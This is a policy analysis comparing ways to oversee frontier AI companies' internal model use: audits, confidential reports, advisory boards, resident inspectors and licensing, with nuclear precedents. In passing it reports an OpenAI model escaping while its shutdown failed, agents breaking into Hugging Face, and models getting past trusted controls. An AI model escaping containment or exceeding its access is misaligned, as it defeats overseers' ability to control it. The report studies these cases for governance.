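On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's general laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

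Courts have applied general laws to supposedly exempt work before, as when *LEAF v. Hodel* brought DOE's weapons plants under the hazardous waste law. But that law already required permits, and the court only had to decide whether DOE was exempt. The San Francisco court would have to decide for itself that developing advanced AI is an unfair practice. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must also normally have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the main complaint concerns a future catastrophe.

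The case will be hard to win, but it does not depend on anyone releasing a model. An order to halt development would affect internal models as much as public ones.

### How strong the measures are, and who complies

Few of these measures go beyond disclosure where internal use is concerned.

| Measure | Strength for internal use |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure, with penalties for breaking the company's own framework |
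| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, with registration and a power to make further rules |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable rules if the broad reading is right, but companies set much of the detail |
| CAISI and UK testing agreements | Advice that the company need not answer |
| White House accord | Self-regulation |
| Senate bill of September 2025 | Disclosure on request; its ban applies only to release |
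| Public Citizen lawsuit | A halt to the work, if the court orders one |

Nobody has given AI companies the duty that Congress gave the Secretary of Energy in 1988, to answer an independent adviser's recommendations in public.

The public can check only part of what companies do to comply. Anyone can read a published framework and see whether it covers the subjects on California's list. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a secure portal the state has opened for incident reports and internal-use summaries. But because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell which companies have sent one, how detailed it was or whether an official questioned it.

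California's first annual reports, on incidents and on whistleblowers' complaints, are due from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). They will not name companies. New York's first annual report is not due until January 2028. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a system that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare what a company tells different states, but the public would get no additional information.

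## Which models of oversight could work for internal AI use

The laws in force in 2026 mostly let AI companies describe their own precautions. Researchers, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed five kinds of stronger oversight for internal AI use: internal audit, confidential risk reports, an advisory board, inspectors or auditors inside the company, and a licence or registration for having or using a powerful model. The table shows how well each meets GAO's five elements of effective oversight.

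| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Power to review | Must the company answer? | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Weak | Good | Good, if the directors insist | Only to its own directors | None |
| Confidential risk reports | Weak | Depends on who reads them | Weak | No | Few |
| Advisory board | Good | Good, if it can hire | Good in law | Yes | Good |
| Inspectors or auditors on site | Good, if the government assigns them | Good, but scarce | Very good | Only if the law adds a duty | Depends on the law |
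| Licence | Good | Has to be very good | Good | Yes, or the work stops | Depends on the law |

The five elements do not include speed. GAO wrote them for plants that ran for decades, whereas a company may use an AI model internally for only a few weeks before releasing or replacing it.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to its board of directors instead of to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies commonly have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, credit Schuett with being among the first to suggest this for AI developers, and set out what the auditors could examine:

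- the AI model, including whether its safety tests and refusals are reliable
- the systems around it, such as controls on who can reach an unreleased model, logs and incident response
- the company's decisions, including who may override a safety rule

Audits of a model are the most expensive, and they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems stay valid longer, need fewer AI specialists, and may be the most useful for overseeing internal AI use. When one of OpenAI's models got out in September 2026, the automatic shutdown failed. An auditor who had made staff rehearse a shutdown might have found the fault beforehand.

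Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three at once. Companies could add quick reviews between audits, though these would take up their safety teams' time.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies set up a team to supervise internal AI use and a board to oversee decisions about it. Staff would also write a system card before internal use begins and share it with selected government agencies.

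The best historical support for this approach is Admiral Rickover's naval reactors programme, which was strict without an outside licence. But it depended on a leader willing to enforce standards for decades. An AI company pays its auditors, and its directors can ignore them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns AI in government agencies, adds that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

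Internal auditors may see secrets that a company would never show an outsider. They are therefore a good source for an outside overseer, but they can't replace one. DOE had an internal oversight office, and GAO still found in 2008 that the system lacked independence.

### Confidential risk reports

California already requires summaries of the risks of internal AI use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the federal government collect more. Companies would report quarterly on how far they have automated their AI research and how much human oversight remains, using figures that an auditor could check. They would have to report material changes within four business days.

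Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could also require the test data and methods behind each summary. To enforce this, a government could stop a company from releasing products until its internal use complied, or make executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting that use. Restricting releases is clever because regulators can see a release much more easily than internal use, but it would not affect a company with no plans to release anything.

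Having to explain in writing why work is safe can itself be useful, and Britain licensed AWE partly for that reason. But AWE knew that an inspector would read its explanation and could refuse the licence, whereas DOE left some of its own plants' safety analyses unapproved.

An official who receives only a report cannot easily tell whether it is true. ARI proposes sending in government examiners, so that oversight includes inspection. Reports are still useful because they require few resources and help examiners decide where to start.

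### An advisory board for AI

An AI version of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would have a legal right of access to each frontier developer. It would publish recommendations, and a named executive would have to accept or reject them in public.

Some AI proposals contain parts of this. Under OpenAI's June 2026 plan, the government's evaluations would work much like advice. In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that independent evaluators investigate incidents and report to the government, which could then ask a company to change its practices. He relies on companies' reluctance to defy the White House, not on a duty to reply in public.

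The Board's work at Pantex is good evidence that a small staff with only advisory powers can change how dangerous work is done. But in 2026 DOE withheld information and left letters unanswered with few consequences, and an AI company under pressure from competitors might do the same.

Congress could reduce this danger by attaching a consequence to silence, much as it did when it gave the Board a temporary veto at Rocky Flats.

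### Six weeks with an unreleased model

Even a cooperative company could answer an AI board too late. The Secretary of Energy has 45 days to answer the Board. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, before the company's partners received it. If an AI board had given Anthropic the same 45 days, even a recommendation published on the model's first day of use could have gone unanswered until three days after the partners received the model.

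| Event | Date in 2026 | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model; the board publishes its recommendation | 24 February | 0 |
| Use by staff alone ends | 7 April | 42 |
| Reply due | 10 April | 45 |
| Reply due with the extension | 25 May | 90 |
| Plan for acting on it due, without extensions | 9 July | 135 |
| Plan due with both extensions | 7 October | 225 |

These are the latest dates the rules would allow. A company could reply sooner, but it could also reply three days after the internal period had ended. By the time the plan was due, Anthropic was already correcting the system card for two successors. The example also leaves out the time the board would need to learn that the model existed and examine it.

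If the board hears of a model *n* days after staff start using it, examines it for *e* days and gives the company *r* days to reply, the reply is due on day *n* + *e* + *r*. The fraction of the six weeks left at that point is 1 − (*n* + *e* + *r*)/42.

If a new internal model counted as a material change under ARI's plan, Anthropic would have had until 2 March, day 6, to report it. With a week for the examination and three days for the reply, the answer would have come on day 16, with 62 per cent of the period remaining. If Anthropic had instead given a week's notice before its staff began using the model (*n* = −7), the answer would have come on day 3, with 93 per cent remaining.

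Some harm happens faster than an overseer and a company can exchange letters. OpenAI's model kept running for more than two hours after staff learned of its escape in September. Only automatic controls can deal with an emergency like that, so an overseer has to check them beforehand. For slower dangers, such as using a faulty model to build its successor, a board would need some way to stop the company from going ahead until it replied.

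The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that has since been reworked, included such a power for extreme cases. An outside verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could have suspended the model's internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days after a full one. A preliminary suspension ordered in the first week could have lasted for the rest of the six weeks.

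But the bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so a model with weak isolation would rarely qualify. ARI also reserves its emergency orders for severe harm. The orders would take effect immediately and expire after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

An AI board would need a milder power for ordinary disagreements. These rules would fit the six-week case:

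1. The company gives a week's notice before its staff start using a substantially more capable model for ordinary work.
2. The board examines the model and its safeguards during that week, using access it already has.
3. A senior executive answers any recommendation in writing within three days.
4. The model stays in isolated research until the company answers. If the company rejects a serious recommendation, the board can extend this by up to seven days, and only a court can extend it further.

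The last rule would give the company a reason to answer quickly, much as the 5 per cent power limit did for the operator of the WNP-2 reactor. It would also give the board more than an advisory role. The seven-day limit addresses the nuclear Board's complaint about delays under licensing. A company with adequate safeguards would lose little time, especially if it gave notice while it was still testing.

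### Inspectors and auditors inside the company

A week is long enough only for evaluators who already know the company. Leicht therefore wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, where they could read internal messages, look through logs and question executives. Bennett, in an essay about the NRC's resident inspectors, argues that being on site matters less than having broad rights to information and long experience with one company.

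Independent oversight of AI companies has gained political support. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and said Congress should require them at every company. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

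Proposals differ on who should oversee internal AI use. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers licensed by the government. Its July text would require the largest developers to give these verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems, covering both internal use and releases. The verifiers would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limit on their access.

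*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours having private auditors do most of the auditing, under rules that the government sets and enforces. It argues that AI changes too fast and is too specialised for governments to do most of this work, and that using private auditors would keep any single institution from having too much power over AI. Leicht adds that evaluators such as METR already know how these companies work, and that putting officials inside private firms would be too intrusive.

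ARI would start with government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, because it sees no healthy market in private verifiers yet. Private verifiers could take over some of the work later. In the final phase, each company would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second.

ARI's plan is better because an auditor that the company both chooses and pays is not independent enough to be the only check. Companies could still pay for the examiners through compulsory fees, as British nuclear sites do.

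Inspectors may also grow too friendly with the people they see every day. Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once their access no longer depends on an invitation, and he suggests rotating them between companies. He admits that the problem would remain and that the government would have to oversee the evaluators too. Overseeing them is still easier than overseeing a company with no one inside. The nuclear Board's resident inspectors saw how people really worked at Pantex and Los Alamos, but they had no power to stop dangerous work.

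### Permission to have or use a model

A licence would provide that power. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to licensing internal use. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet federal safety standards. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research.

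The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Schiff, would create a full licensing system, but as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a company would need approval only to release a model. A company could therefore keep its best system for internal use and never apply for a license.

Registration is a weaker version of the same idea. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a registration rule much like New York's, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for not filing. That is not much more than the $7,000 worth of AI that each of OpenAI's heaviest users consumed daily.

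The American rules on dangerous pathogens show that possession can trigger oversight. Britain's licence for the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) is the best evidence that a regulator can also control secret work of national importance without stopping it.

Critics doubt that anyone knows what an AI regulator should require. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) finds it more practical to evaluate a model before it helps build its successor than to ban AI that improves itself. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. He also asks what would count as self-improvement, such as whether a coding agent that makes a training system run better would qualify.

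The AEC faced the same problem when it began licensing reactors, and worked out its criteria while deciding on applications. So a regulator does not need to wait for complete criteria, but it will make some bad decisions while it learns. It could limit the damage by allowing isolated research under a general licence and requiring approval only for wider use. Companies would also still be able to run the small, closely watched trials that teach them how a new model behaves.

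### Regulating the company instead of the model

Any of these arrangements needs a rule for whom it covers. Most existing rules count the computing operations used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this measure is already failing and that the law should cover large AI developers as companies. Ball later joined the White House science office.

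The main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly because it spent more time working on each answer, yet its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the usual threshold of 10^26.

Counting the computing used to develop a model is also hard, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, the computing that produced artificial training data, and the computing an older model used to improve the new one's design. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would be worse, because it would give companies a reason not to look for that behaviour.

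Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that oversight cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The choice of what triggers coverage makes a large difference to the oversight of internal use.

| Rule | Computing test | Spending test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | None | More than $500 million in a year |
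| FRONTIER Act (July), large developers | More than 10^26 operations | At least $1 billion in three years | More than $50 million in three years |
| ARI | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million in a year | None |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion in a year | None |

A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on a powerful model and sold nothing would escape the main duties under California law and the FRONTIER Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it, and so would ARI's if its model were large enough. Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that it would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing, officials could not extend the law to cover it.

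A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting itself into several smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They admit that they have no very good answer for a future in which many small companies can build dangerous models.

Regulating the company as an institution suits internal AI use because the danger often comes as much from how the company uses and monitors the model as from the model itself. The same model is riskier if staff give it access to internal computers or if its monitoring fails. American law tends to regulate banks as institutions, and a bank's activities can also become dangerous overnight. It tends to regulate medicines as products, and a medicine usually stays the same after it leaves the factory.

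Covering the company rather than individual models also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the developer report at regular intervals and whenever it makes a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. They do not say how strict the duties should be, and their trigger could support anything from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

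### Government contracts and other leverage

Even a good law may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for 13 six-week periods like the one at Anthropic. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers to halt work would take effect much sooner.

The government could act faster as a customer, by refusing to buy AI from any company that keeps inspectors away from its internal models. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used its grants this way in genetic engineering, but its rules never bound companies that took no NIH money. A department that relies on an AI model may be as reluctant to punish its supplier as the Atomic Energy Commission was to punish its contractors.

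Stix and colleagues suggest a friendlier exchange, in which companies tell the government about their internal systems and get help with energy supplies and security. Such help might appeal even to a company that sells nothing to the government.

Ordering companies to cooperate is harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) found it unclear what legal authority would let the president make companies submit their models for vetting. Leicht thinks that companies will give in anyway to avoid a fight with the White House, and that formal agreements and contracts with evaluators could make the arrangement more stable. He would prefer a law. A system that depends on the White House's wishes can disappear when those wishes change, as some of the Board's access did in 2026.

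### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The head of an AI company answers mainly to directors and investors, who may profit from moving faster, rather than to Congress, as the Secretary of Energy does. ARI would require each company to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, so an overseer would at least know whom to ask. But a public reply from that officer would carry less weight than one from the Secretary, so an AI oversight board would need the power to impose fines or a temporary hold.

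Unlike the weapons plants, AI companies also have rivals. An inspector who moved from one company to another could unintentionally carry valuable ideas with them. Kwon and Casper accept this concern as legitimate, but point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators routinely handle confidential information. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, without taking copies. Companies could still use confidentiality as a general excuse, as NNSA sometimes did in 2026.

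Experts are scarcer too, and many of them work for the companies. Leicht considers METR the closest thing to a complete evaluator and says most other groups could not yet do the whole job. The nuclear Board also struggled to recruit at first, but it eventually had about 60 technical experts. Sixty experts split among five frontier developers would allow a team of 12 for each, which seems achievable. However, people who leave a company to inspect it may still have friends or shares there.

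Location matters much less for software. The Board's inspectors can stand in the building where technicians take a weapon apart, but an AI model can run in several data centres at once, and staff can turn one approved model into many variants. Inspectors' rights of access should therefore cover the model and the company's computer accounts, wherever they are. A law tied to particular sites would invite disputes like those over NNSA's blacked-out reports from Nevada.

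AI is easier to oversee in one respect, because much of the work leaves an automatic record, including changes to code, the commands an agent gives and the computing power it uses. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to such records and to staff messages at AI companies. Some of the monitoring would run on systems the companies already operate. Inspectors could also rerun a test or replay a failure, whereas repeating a reactor accident would be dangerous.

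Logs are useful only if the company keeps them. OpenAI was not monitoring every use of models with tools when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to keep continuous records of how they change and test their internal systems. Inspectors would probably need AI to search so much material, and would then have to check that the AI had not missed anything important.

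### Keeping the overseer alive

The Board had strong formal rights but lost much of their benefit within about two years. An AI overseer could fail the same way, so its founding law should assume that some future government will neglect or dislike it.

- Funding: companies should pay fees that the law sets, so that neither they nor a hostile official can cut off the money. The fees in the July FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registration.
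- Appointments: members should stay until their successors arrive, perhaps for up to a year, whether or not the body has a quorum. Senior staff should be able to demand information and impose short holds when seats are empty.
- Access: the company should have to grant a request unless a named executive refuses it in writing within a day. The disputed use of the model would then pause until a court or senior official had decided.
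- Publication: the overseer should publish its findings on fixed dates, with a count of refusals and late replies. The law should require these reports even when the body has no members.

These rules would have helped with several of the Board's problems. For example, its acting chairman would not have had to leave in October 2025, and NNSA could not have left a request undecided for four months. But no rule can force a president to nominate good people, and after *Trump v. Slaughter*, fixed terms may not stop a president from firing members who can order work to stop.

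State regulators would therefore be a valuable backup. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

Standards can also weaken over time. Under ARI's plan, officials could relax a technical requirement as the science improved, but could not lower the margin of safety. That protection would have been useful in 2026, when both DOE and the NRC were loosening their rules. However, the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Board lost its quorum largely because nobody acted in time, so requiring a review would be safer than letting the plan expire automatically.

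### A ranking and its conditions

For internal AI use, the five arrangements rank as follows:

1. A licence that covers the company's safeguards, with inspectors to check them
2. Inspectors with a legal right of access but no licence behind them
3. An advisory board with short deadlines and a temporary hold
4. Confidential risk reports
5. Internal audit

A licence ranks first because the company cannot proceed without the regulator's approval, so the company has a reason to answer questions and to want the regulator properly staffed. The other four models depend more on goodwill or on someone else stepping in. Inspectors rank above an advisory board because the most serious gap in current law is how little officials know, and a board without people on site would have the same problem. The bottom two are still worth requiring, but neither gives outsiders a way to check what the company tells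 them.

A licence remains the first choice only if the regulator has usable criteria, enough experts and the ability to decide within days. In late 2026 the United States did not meet all of these conditions. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models under criteria it had not specified. A licence that depends on unspecified criteria could become a formality or a political favour. Until the regulator is ready, inspectors should come first, because their findings would help it write the criteria.

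Inspectors would become a worse option than an advisory board if companies could choose their own auditors and keep the results private. If Congress will not create any new body, better risk reports are the most realistic improvement, since California and New York already have the legal basis for them.

The ranking also depends on how dangerous internal AI use is. Lorica thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is fairly low and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. If he is right, the burden of a licence could outweigh its benefits, and reports with occasional audits might be enough. The modest harm that companies disclosed in 2026 gives his view some support, but the same incidents showed models getting past controls that their developers had trusted. If a more capable model could do serious and lasting damage within hours, only a check before staff start using it could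 prevent that damage, so even an imperfect licence would be better than excellent inspectors who could only write a report.
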